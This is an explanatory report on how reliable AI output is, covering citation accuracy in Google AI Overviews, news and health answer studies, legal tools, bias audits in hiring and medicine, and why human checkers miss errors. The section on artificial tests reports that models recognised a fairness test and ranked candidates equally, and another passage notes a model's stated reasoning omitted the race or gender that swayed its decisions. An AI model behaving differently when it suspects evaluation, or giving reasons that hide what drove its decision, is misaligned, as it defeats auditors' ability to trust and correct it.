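Citations can fail in a similar way. Staff at the Finnish broadcaster Yle coined the term "ceremonial citations" for links that make an answer look well researched but do not support it. The largest counts of these come from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected 7,583 overviews for *Measuring Google AI Overviews* by running trending searches in March and April 2026. They used a language model to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with the text of the pages the overview cited.

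The cited pages supported 89% of the claims and did not mention another 7.0%. At least one page contradicted 2.7%, and the pages disagreed with one another about 1.4%. For example, one overview said that Artemis II orbits the Moon, while its sources described a flight around the Moon without entering orbit. Xu and colleagues point out that someone who reads only the overview cannot detect such a contradiction. How accurately an overview represented a source was largely unrelated to the source's quality, so better sources alone would not solve the problem.

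Some of the 11% of claims found to lack proper support may be sound. The researchers did not read social media and video pages, and if those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the share would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts had also often changed by the time the researchers saved them, which made correct overviews look wrong. Anyone who later checks an answer based on a changing page will have the same difficulty.

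In September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues put 3,611 health questions to Google for *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026). They estimate that the cited pages supported only 57% of the statements that had citations in Google's overviews, with a plausible range of 45% to 69%. One overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of the cited pages advised. By contrast, Xu and colleagues found support for 95% of health claims, though from only 74 overviews.

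Part of this gap comes from what each team counted as support. Xu and colleagues compared each claim with every page the overview cited, so a claim could pass even if its own link led to the wrong page. Agnoli and colleagues tested each statement against the pages cited for it. Their questions were also much longer than typical searches, but they found similar results when they kept only the shorter questions.

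The checking programs also differed. Agnoli and colleagues used a program that was stricter than people, and they corrected for this. In a sample of 100 statements, the program found support for 54% and human coders for 67%. Xu and colleagues used a model that matched human judgments on 98 of 100 claims, but their rules accepted loose support. For example, they counted a claim about when the 2026 Oscars would end as supported, although the only cited page with that time was about the 2025 ceremony. The figures of 11% and 43% for unsupported claims therefore measure different things.

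An unsupported claim may still be true. Agnoli and colleagues also graded the overviews against doctors' criteria and found that answers with better-supported statements were no more accurate. Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them, possibly because the model produces the answer largely from its weights and the system then finds pages to go with it. The researchers could not confirm this explanation, but if it is right, readers can use an overview's citations for further reading, but the citations may not show where its claims came from.

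### How often answers about the news mislead

The EBU study is the broadest attempt to measure all these faults together. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them. They rated an accuracy issue "significant" if it could materially mislead the reader, and recorded smaller errors as "some issues". For sourcing and the other criteria, a problem was "significant" if it materially affected that aspect of the answer. Each broadcaster's project team then checked that the evidence supported every "significant" rating.

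The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. The study's press release, EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), gives 45% in its headline as the share of cases in which assistants misrepresent the news. This overstates the finding, because the sourcing figure includes answers with no direct link, which are hard to check but may describe the news correctly.

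Gemini also raised the average, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the sourcing figure drops from 31% to 18% and the overall figure from 45% to about 34%. Rates of accuracy problems were much closer across the assistants, at 18% to 22%, so the accuracy figure is a better guide to how often such answers misled people at the time.

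The wording of the requests may have contributed. Each one told the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, an instruction few ordinary users would add, and Gemini's answers often credited the broadcaster but linked to another source or to nothing. The raters also worked for organisations that fear losing readers to these assistants and want more control over how AI companies use their content. The study did not apply the same criteria to articles by journalists, so its results can't be used to judge how much worse the assistants were.

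The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, and its own results improved in the second round. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31% to 25%. Gemini and Copilot became more accurate, but ChatGPT and Perplexity did not. The comparison is rough because it rests on 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. The BBC also switched from paid to free versions of several products, which probably hid some progress, and asked fewer questions about developing stories, which probably made the second test easier.

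A year later, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) added a comparison that the EBU study lacked. The US radio network and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked chatbots about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. They asked about each story in two ways, with a neutral question and with one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Although the propaganda was deliberate, the test shows how well an assistant handles unreliable pages when its user wants a correct answer.

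Six chatbots with web access debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as debunking a story if it challenged the story at the start, assessed it accurately somewhere in the text and reached the right conclusion. NPR then compared the chatbots with ordinary search. A chatbot failed if its answer did not challenge the story at all, and a search engine failed if every relevant link on the first page repeated the story. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than either. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but Bing's did not.

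This is good evidence that a chatbot can be a better starting point than a page of links. But NPR judged the gist of each answer and did not check every sentence, so an answer could pass despite an altered quotation or a poor citation. Google objected that such questions are rare. The questions also concerned stories that NewsGuard had already investigated, and smaller falsehoods may be harder to catch. When the Stanford researchers changed one detail in their questions about US and Canadian news, Grok 4's accuracy dropped to 70% and GPT-5's to 19%.

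Other recent results are less favourable. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (May 2026) reported on a Forum AI study that found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections. Long answers are at a disadvantage on this measure because one error is enough to fail an answer. The EBU's 20% counts only errors that could materially mislead, so the two figures do not show that accuracy has declined.

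### Health answers and case notes

In the health overviews that Agnoli and colleagues graded, missing information was a bigger problem than false statements. The overviews earned 54% of the available points for accuracy and 22% for completeness. Missing content also caused 89% of the lost accuracy points, and stated errors caused the other 11%. The doctors wrote their criteria for somewhat longer chatbot answers, which probably lowered the completeness score.

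The stated errors could still be serious. For 2,065 of the questions, doctors had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22% of the overviews made at least one such claim. An example of a claim to avoid is advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. When the question described a possible emergency, however, 95% of the overviews referred the person to care with suitable urgency.

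These rates do not apply to the notes that AI tools write from a medical consultation or a social worker's visit. Software first has to transcribe the conversation, and speech recognition can insert words that nobody spoke. The model then condenses the transcript. If it omits a patient's remark that the pain began after a change of medicine, the note may still read well. The doctor who was in the room might notice the omission, but a colleague who reads the note a month later is unlikely to notice it without a recording. Measuring the error rate therefore requires comparing the notes with what people said, since a review of the notes alone would miss most omissions.

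### Legal research tools

Specialist legal tools retrieve from databases of genuine cases, which should make invented cases less likely, but they still produce errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in leading tools of this kind. Magesh and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination if it is wrong about the law or cites a source that does not support it, so these rates cover much more than invented cases. The tools they tested are now at least a year old, and the models behind such products have improved greatly, so the rates are a poor guide to how current tools perform.

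The legal database Lexis plans to label suspect citations in court opinions by type, with categories that separate invention from distortion. A citation may be wholly fictional, or it may combine a made-up case name with the reference number of a real case. In other citations the case is real, but the quotation or the holding (the point of law that the court decided) is fictional. Courts that sanction lawyers for relying on AI have encountered both invention and distortion, and the UNC Law Library describes misstated law from real cases as the trickier problem.

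## How bias enters the output, and how it is measured

A single output cannot reveal bias, as the council memo's sentence about Adaeze Okafor showed, so researchers compare outputs for inputs that differ in one trait. They have run millions of these comparisons, and the results often contradict each other.

### Where the differences come from

In pretraining, a model learns which words tend to appear together. If its training text describes men as leaders more often than it does women, "leader" becomes slightly more probable after a man's name, even if nobody intended this. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that even much simpler programs, which represent a word only by the words that appear near it, reproduce associations like those psychologists measure in people. Some kinds of writing are also rare in the data.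 *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) puts African American Language at between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major datasets, and notes that data filters remove it disproportionately.

Post-training adds the preferences of the people who compare outputs. Developers often train a reward model to predict those preferences, then train the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Reward models often give lower scores to text in African American Language, according to research that *Dialect vs Demographics* cites. But post-training can also bias output in the opposite direction. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, found that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates. They suggest, only as a hypothesis, that developers' efforts to correct bias caused this.

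The wording of the request also affects bias in the output. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models by having them play job seekers and rate their interest in a job from 1 to 10. When the advertisement contained coded hints of exclusion, the Black personas gave the lowest ratings, about 6.8, regardless of gender. Real applicants might react the same way, so the models may be imitating them well. But an employer who used these ratings to decide where to advertise would reach fewer Black applicants.

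The order in which candidates are listed also affects how models rank them. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) asked five models to rank candidates in groups of four, and the candidate listed first gained about a tenth of a place on average. This effect was small, but at least comparable to any effect of race or gender they measured on the same rankings. If a council lists applicants alphabetically and surnames differ between ethnic groups, the order could favour some ethnic groups over others.

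A model that seems unbiased in a simple test can also show bias when the prompt includes details of a real workplace. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models real résumés under different names and told them not to discriminate. Without details about the employer, each of the four open-weight models tested had interview rates that differed by less than 2 percentage points between groups. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, one Mistral model's interview rate became 11 points higher for Black candidates than for White ones, and three commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. Asking the commercial models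 to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also limited them to accepting the top 10% of candidates.

### Rejecting a stereotype and still applying it

If someone asks a current assistant whether women make worse leaders, it will almost certainly reject the idea. That answer is weak evidence about how the same model will summarise a woman's staff file.

Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues found in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) that most of the models they tested passed direct tests of bias but still produced stereotyped pairings in a word-association test. According to *Could you be wrong* (2025), the model receives two names, such as John and Sara, and a list of words that might include "professional", "baby" and "kitchen", and has to match the words to the names.

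A likely explanation is that the two requests resemble different parts of the training. Direct questions about stereotypes look like the examples developers use in post-training, so the model will very probably reject the stereotype. A request to summarise a file does not resemble those examples, so associations from pretraining can still affect which word comes next, and nothing in the network forces the two outputs to agree.

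Word associations are only indirect evidence of how a model makes decisions, however, and psychologists still dispute what the human version of the test measures. Karvonen and Marks came closer to practice by examining 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's interview decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender. The model's written reasoning did not mention race or gender in any of these cases. A manager who reads the reasons for a rejection may therefore find them all sensible and job-related, and still not know whether the candidate would have been offered an interview under another name.

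### How a paired audit works

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a paired audit with about 6,000 real US job advertisements. For each one they built four pairs of fictitious candidates, identical except that one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black name. They asked each model for a one-word decision on whether to call the candidate. GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in 94% of the 24,024 pairs. In 953 pairs it accepted only the White-named candidate, and in 443 only the Black-named one. The gap in callback rates is the difference between those two numbers divided by the number of pairs:

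(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points

Only the 1,396 split pairs contain information about the gap. If the names made no difference, each split would be like a coin toss, and the two counts would typically differ by about the square root of 1,396, or 37. They differed by 510, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

The same reasoning shows how many pairs an audit needs. Let d be the share of pairs that split and g the true gap. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs roughly

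7.85 × d / g²

pairs. With 5.8% of pairs splitting, a gap of 2 points requires about 1,100 pairs, and a gap of half a point about 18,000. If the council tested its tool on 50 files, it could expect about three split pairs, and even if all three favoured the same group, that could easily be luck.

A name also hints at class and age, so an audit needs several names for each group. The auditor also needs to know how often repeated runs of the same request give different results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a test in which a clinical agent chose a different action in 8.7% of repeated runs. If changing the patient's name also altered the action in about 9% of cases, that alone would not be evidence of bias.

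### The four-fifths rule

A statistically significant gap between groups may still be too small to matter in practice. In 1978, US federal agencies published the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb for real selection decisions. Under the rule, a process deserves scrutiny if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate.

Suppose the council's tool shortlists 50 of 100 White applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants. The ratio is 45/50, or 90%, so the tool passes. The council then tightens its criteria, and the tool shortlists 10 White applicants and 5 Black applicants. The gap is still five points, but the ratio is now 50%, so the tool fails.

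Strict selection can turn the same small difference in scores into a failure. Suppose the scores of two groups follow identical bell curves, except that one curve sits a tenth of a standard deviation lower. A pass mark that admits half of the higher group admits 46% of the lower group, a ratio of 92%. If the pass mark admits only 2% of the higher group, it admits about 1.6% of the lower one, and the ratio falls to 78%. An employer with hundreds of applicants for each job therefore has reason to worry about score gaps that would hardly matter to an employer with three.

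The rule ignores sample size, even though a difference such as ten shortlisted applicants against five could be due to chance. It also compares real applicants, whose qualifications may differ, while a paired audit holds qualifications fixed. A tool can therefore pass the rule and still treat candidates with identical qualifications differently, or fail it without responding to anyone's race.

### Hiring audits that disagree

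In the best-known early study, now mainly of historical interest, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested three models on 550 real résumés in 2024, according to HR Dive. The University of Washington reported that the models favoured White-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names 11% of the time, and never preferred Black men's names to White men's. These were embedding models, which convert texts into lists of numbers so that software can rank résumés by their similarity to a job description. They do not write answers as chatbots do, so the figures are weak evidence of how chatbots behave.

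Jiafu An and colleagues found a more mixed result in chat models. In VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), they describe how five models scored about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100. All five scored women higher than equally qualified men, and most scored Black men lower than White men. GPT-3.5 Turbo put Black women 0.38 points above White men and Black men 0.30 points below them. An audit of race alone would have nearly missed these gaps, because the advantage for Black women largely cancelled the penalty for Black men. An earlier version of the study, *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), gives an overall difference between Black and White candidates of only 0.07 points.

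With a pass mark of 80, which about 35% of applicants reached, the penalty lowered a Black man's chance of advancing by 1.4 percentage points. The resulting ratio of about 96% is well above the 80% threshold of the four-fifths rule. But An and colleagues estimate that a gap of this size could affect about 150,000 Black men across the US labour force if employers used such tools only for entry-level jobs.

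Gao and colleagues found that the direction of bias changed between older and newer models. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured White names by 2.1 points and men by 1.9. None of the 13 models they tested from 2024 or later significantly favoured White names, and nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Most of the newer models also favoured women, one of them by 5.8 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender. The researchers think that developers first overcorrected and then moved closer to neutrality. The OpenAI models fit that explanation, but other models from 2026 still favoured Black names.

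GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured women when An and colleagues asked for a score and men when Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or no. The two teams also used different résumés and prompts, and perhaps different versions of the model, so it is unclear which difference reversed the result. Still, the results show that a finding such as "this model favours women" is incomplete unless it specifies the task.

Two audits from late 2026 add to the disagreement. Vohra and Ravikiran tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models on job applications, loan applications and emergency patients. The models rated the cases, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked them. None of the 36 comparisons planned in advance remained significant after correction for the number of tests. In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, the models shortlisted 56% of applicants, and the gap between Black and White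 names was 0.2 percentage points, within the margin of error. This is good evidence that any name effect in that task is very small. The results from the lending and medical rankings were less precise and could have missed a modest gap.

*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found a consistent gap in salary estimates in favour of men. The researchers made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate a salary, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The male versions had the higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1.0% to 2.8%. For GPT-4o mini as an ordinary recruiter, the average difference was $899, although on a single résumé either the male or the female version could receive the higher estimate.

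But the men's résumés also contained words such as "decisive" and the women's words such as "empathetic", because people often describe men and women in those terms. When Keita and colleagues gave both versions the same descriptions, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Much of the gap therefore came from the wording. Such wording could still harm women whose referees describe them as warm and supportive, and hiding applicants' names would not prevent that. The models, which included GPT-3.5, were also older than those Vohra and Ravikiran tested.

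In these audits, newer models mostly show small gaps in shortlisting, and the significant gaps usually favour women and minority applicants. The larger gaps that Karvonen and Marks found also favoured these groups. The audits therefore do not support the common claim that language models generally reject women and minority applicants because of their names. But an employer that treats White or male applicants worse is still discriminating, and the audits do not rule out bias in pay or with a particular company's prompt.

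### Dialect

Dialect can signal a person's race even when no name is given. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave models texts in African American English and in standard American English and asked about the writers. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. Training with human feedback had made the models' open statements about race more positive, but their judgments based on dialect remained negative.

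The result has held up in newer models. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, yes-or-no questions about short texts. All 19 rated people with Black names more hireable than people with White names when only the names differed, by an average of 3 points. But when he changed the dialect and kept the meaning, they all rated the writer of the African American English version less hireable, by an average of 31 points.

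The models were also 77 points less likely to call the dialect version professional in tone. Törnberg argues that there is no linguistic reason for this penalty, because the dialect has consistent grammatical rules. The lower ratings for professionalism may accurately reflect what employers expect, but that would not justify the lower ratings for intelligence, which 16 of the 19 models also gave. A more serious limit is that Törnberg constructed the texts himself, with 15 pairs for most questions, so the exact size of the gap may not carry over to real applications.

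Comparison can make dialect bias worse. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used 2,019 real tweets in African American English, each paired with a standard English version of the same message. Three models rated the messages on traits such as intelligence and politeness. The gaps between the ratings for the two dialects were larger when the models saw both versions together than when they rated each one alone, though this was less consistent across other versions of Llama. Shortlisting usually involves comparing applicants, so a test that scores them one at a time could underestimate the bias.

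Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that auditors can most easily see, such as a lower score for "Lakisha" than for "Emily". A lower score for a turn of phrase is harder to spot because it can pass as a judgment about writing. This would explain why the same models favour minority names and penalise minority speech. If he is right, a tool could do well on every name-based audit in this section and still mark down an applicant for the way she writes.

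### Clinical recommendations and care records

The largest audit in medicine tested labels that doctors might see in a patient's notes. Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients labelled high-income, and no further tests more often for those labelled low-income, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended mental-health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as for other patients. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that the differences did not match what doctors would recommend.

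Bias has to be defined carefully here because some of these labels can be relevant to the task. A doctor might reasonably keep a homeless patient in hospital longer because the patient has nowhere to recover. Income is harder to justify as a reason to order different scans for patients with the same symptoms.

The direction of the bias also changes with the complaint. Tessler, Omar and colleagues, in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, tested twelve models on 100 invented cases. The models recommended mental-health referral 12 points less often for Black transgender women than for patients whose background was not described, and 8 points less often for homeless patients. In Omar's emergency cases, models had recommended more such referrals for similar groups. The gaps shrank when the notes contained clearer diagnostic information, which suggests that a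 patient's background has most influence when the symptoms don't point to a clear answer.

Young and Matthews found no reliable difference by race or sex in how models responded to patients in pain. They tested 17 models on 56 written cases, varying the patient's race and sex through a label or a name. About 69 of the 1,386 comparisons in their main study would look significant by chance alone, but none did after correction. Pain ratings were equal to within one point on a ten-point scale. The results for opioids were less certain, since one part of the study could not exclude gaps of about 20 points. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. Depending on the model and its settings, the same White man received a high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses.

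These audits all tested decisions made by models. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) tested summaries of case notes, which councils already use models to write. He took records of 617 older people from a London council, made a male and a female version of each, and had four models summarise both. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences. Google's Gemma used about 5% more words about physical health for men and described their difficulties more directly. It used "complex", often to describe a medical history, 167 times for men and 105 times for women. In one pair of summaries, the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" after a fall, while the woman had "subsequent health complications".

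The female summary in that pair is vague but not false. Rickman searched the summaries for invented diagnoses and found only 18, out of about 1.6 million opportunities, so the difference came mainly from omission. A social worker who compared the woman's summary with her file might notice that it left things out, but would not know that a man's summary would have included them. Because councils allocate care according to need, milder language could lead to less help, though Rickman did not measure whether it does. Both models date from 2024.

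### Political slant

The definition of bias includes viewpoint, which can affect how a model treats people as well as ideas. Karvonen and Marks cite earlier research that found bias by political affiliation in hiring. The more common worry is that an assistant's answers favour one side of a public argument.

One way to test for political bias is to give the model a political questionnaire and place its answers on a scale from left to right. This is quick, but it forces a choice that few users ask for, and a model that picks "agree" on a form may give a balanced essay when someone asks an ordinary question. A paired audit is closer to normal use. The auditor asks, for example, for the best case for rent control and then the best case against it, and compares the two answers' length, quality and number of warnings. Researchers can also ask people from different parties how slanted an answer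 seems, but this measures perception, and the results depend on who the raters are.

All of these measures need a standard of neutrality, and people disagree about what it should be. Treating both sides equally works for rent control, where much of the dispute is about values, but much less well for whether vaccines cause autism, where equally strong essays would misrepresent the evidence. Matching average public opinion would make the right answer depend on the country and the year. A model that declines every political question would look perfectly neutral in a paired audit but be useless to a student writing an essay on politics. A single score for political bias therefore depends on a decision about which disagreements are legitimate, and readers need to know that decision to use the score.

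### Artificial tests and human judges

A reasonable objection to most of these audits is that no employer uses models the way they do. Gao and colleagues gave the model a short profile and allowed it a one-word answer, whereas real systems include company instructions, several stages and usually a person. Current models may also recognise that they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the same application under four names, the models ranked the candidates equal every time. Asked afterwards what the request was for, they described a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. The researchers had to vary the applications to disguise the comparison.

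This objection weakens reassuring results as much as alarming ones. Karvonen and Marks found larger gaps when they made the prompt more realistic. A council that wants to know how its tool behaves has to test it with the council's own instructions and documents. Lawsuits may force some companies to run such audits. In June 2026 a US judge ruled that Workday, which sells screening software to large employers, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black, female and older applicants, though the ruling did not decide whether the claims are true.

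The other objection is that people are biased too, and the evidence for that is strong. Keita and colleagues cite a review of more than 140 field experiments in 30 countries, which found widespread racial and ethnic discrimination in hiring and little change over time. In a 2004 US experiment, applications with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than identical ones with Black-sounding names. The callback rate for Black-sounding names was therefore 67% of the rate for White-sounding names, which would fail the four-fifths rule. A later experiment with about 83,000 applications to large US companies found a smaller gap of 2.1 percentage points, or 1.6 in the adjusted figure that Gao and colleagues use. In medicine, Young and Matthews cite a study of emergency patients with similar pain scores, in which 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid.

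Given that record, a current model that shortlists Black and White names at almost the same rate could be less biased than some recruiters. But Gao and colleagues compared their models with an earlier experiment, not with recruiters reading the same files, and callback rates in the two settings may differ a great deal. The comparison also leaves out dialect, where the gaps in models are large and no figures are available for people judging the same texts. In practice, employers seldom choose between a model and a person. A recruiter usually sees the model's recommendation and may copy its bias, so their joint decision is what matters to an applicant.

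## Why the people meant to catch errors often miss them

Many organisations count on people to stop a model's errors. A recruiter, for example, can reject a model's recommendation, and a council officer can look up a reference before sending a memo. Their success depends on whether they check at all, and then on how well they spot errors in work that is usually sound.

### When a check is worth its cost

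A check pays when the loss it prevents, on average, is greater than its cost. Let p be the chance that an output contains a serious error, d the chance that a check catches it, and C the cost of an error that gets through. A check that costs k is then worth making when

p × d × C > k

Suppose a council's AI assistant drafts 1,000 replies to residents each month. Checking a reply costs £5 in staff time and catches 90% of errors, and each uncaught error costs the council £100 to put right. If 8% of the replies contain an error, a check saves £7.20 on average (0.08 × 0.9 × £100), which is more than it costs. Staff therefore check every reply, and they miss 8 of the 80 errors.

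A better model then halves the error rate to 4%. A check now saves only £3.60, so the council stops checking and all 40 errors reach residents, five times as many as before. Without checks, the error rate would have to fall to 0.8% to bring that number back down to 8.

The council's decision makes sense if only its own costs count. It used to spend £5,000 on checks and £800 on errors, and it now spends £4,000 on errors alone. But if each error also costs a resident £200, perhaps through a missed payment, a check is still worth £10.80 at the lower error rate. At that error rate, the total cost to the council and residents would be £6,200 a month with every reply checked, compared with £12,000 with no checks.

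The formula also assumes that the checker knows p. Staff at the council cannot tell from an average error rate which replies contain the errors, so they have no good way to choose a few to check. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a study of AI tools in regulated firms, estimates that to keep errors within a set limit, reviewers have to check all the output of a tool that gives no sign of its confidence. When the tool had to cite sources and state its confidence, reviewers could skip about half the output, and errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 configurations.

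### What people say about their own checking

Few people do this calculation, but the reasons they give for not checking match its terms. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,503 US adults from May 2025. Some respondents did not check because the task was unimportant (a low C). Others trusted the output (a low p), and one objected to the time checking takes "because I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step". Another had checked at first but became more trusting after using AI for a long time, much as the council did.

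In the same survey, 75% of those who answered said they check AI output at least sometimes. That figure comes from 890 usable answers to an open question. "Sometimes" covers a wide range of habits, and only 13% said they always check. A quarter described comparing the output with another source, though others may do so without mentioning it. Google, which sells AI products, ran the survey with the Ad Council, a US non-profit that produces public-service advertising.

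About 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. This is a sensible way to save time, but it will miss errors that seem plausible in fluent text. For example, readers have no reason to look up an invented article if its title is believable.

In *Alignment Debt* (2025), 85% of about 410 surveyed users said that they cross-check AI output against outside sources. But Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*, report that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. Both figures can be true, because someone who usually checks may still have skipped it once. Neither figure shows what share of outputs people check before using them, which matters most for uncaught errors.

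The surveys are more useful for showing who checks less. Campus Technology's *Generative AI Could Inhibit Critical Thinking* (2025) describes a survey by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon researchers of 319 people who used AI at work at least weekly. Those with more confidence in AI reported thinking less critically about its output, while those with more confidence in their own skills reported thinking more critically. In *Alignment Debt*, users with poor internet connections checked slightly less often, probably because checking also needs a connection.

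All of these figures are self-reported, and most people know they ought to check. In *Do Employees Double-Check AI?*, Chang-Chien, Shen and Perdana (2026) propose a better test. They plan to give people a literature review with invented citations and misleading conclusions, vary the time pressure, and use computer logs to record what people check.

### Looking for errors that are rarely there

Someone who does check may still miss the error, and this becomes more likely as errors become rarer. Karen Feigh, an engineer at Georgia Tech, studies how people work with automated systems. In *Catching AI’s mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), republished by the Kansas Press Association, she compares checking AI output to screening bags at an airport, where inspectors miss unusual threats more often than common ones because they find it easy to conclude that a rare threat is absent. Checking a system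 that usually performs well can also feel unproductive, and people may gradually become less vigilant.

Suppose the council ignores its calculation and keeps checking every reply after the error rate falls to 4%. If its staff become less attentive and catch 70% of errors instead of 90%, they miss 12 of the 40 errors, whereas before they missed 8 of 80. If they catch fewer than 80%, they miss more errors than they did before the model improved.

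These catch rates are invented. The effect may be smaller for documents than for luggage, because a screener has to notice an object in an image within seconds, while an officer can look up every reference in a memo whether or not it seems odd. Attention matters more for faults that no lookup reveals, such as a missing qualification.

### Experiments with deliberately bad advice

Researchers plant errors in a model's output to measure how often people accept them. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven reasoning questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. The best-known question of this type asks how much a ball costs if a bat and the ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

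In the first of three experiments by Shaw and Nave, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the correct answer to some questions, chosen at random, and a tempting wrong answer to the others. People consulted it on just over half the questions. When they did, they followed its correct answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny.

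The 80% figure overstates the harm, because many of these people would have given the same wrong answer without help. Those who worked alone got 46% of the questions right. Those with access to ChatGPT got 71% right when its answer was correct and 32% when it was wrong. Correct advice therefore raised accuracy by 25 percentage points, and wrong advice lowered it by about 14. If people behaved the same way however accurate the assistant was overall, access would raise average accuracy as long as the assistant was right more than about 36% of the time. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be reasonable.

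People with access to ChatGPT rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for those without it, and those who saw more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. They could have checked each answer with a little arithmetic. In the later experiments, time pressure changed how well people did, as did combining payment for correct answers with feedback on each one, but neither removed the effect of faulty advice.

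Professionals with relevant training also follow bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

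Doctors who received unaltered advice scored 85% on diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice contained errors scored 73%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points, with a plausible range of 8 to 20. Both groups received unaltered advice in three of the six cases, so if the errors affected only the other three, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. Even so, the doctors who received flawed advice probably put the right diagnosis first in more than half of the altered cases.

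Because every group in this trial worked with AI, the result shows that doctors do worse with bad advice than with good advice, but not that they do worse with an imperfect assistant than with none. An assistant that is wrong in half of all cases is also a much harsher test than most doctors would face. A lower error rate would expose them to less bad advice, but it might also make them trust each recommendation more.

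Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people correct a biased tool. They asked 528 people to screen applicants for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. The researchers compared White men with equally qualified Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and simulated the AI recommendations to control the bias. Some sets of recommendations were neutral, some leaned towards one group about as strongly as real screening models had, and some favoured one group every time.

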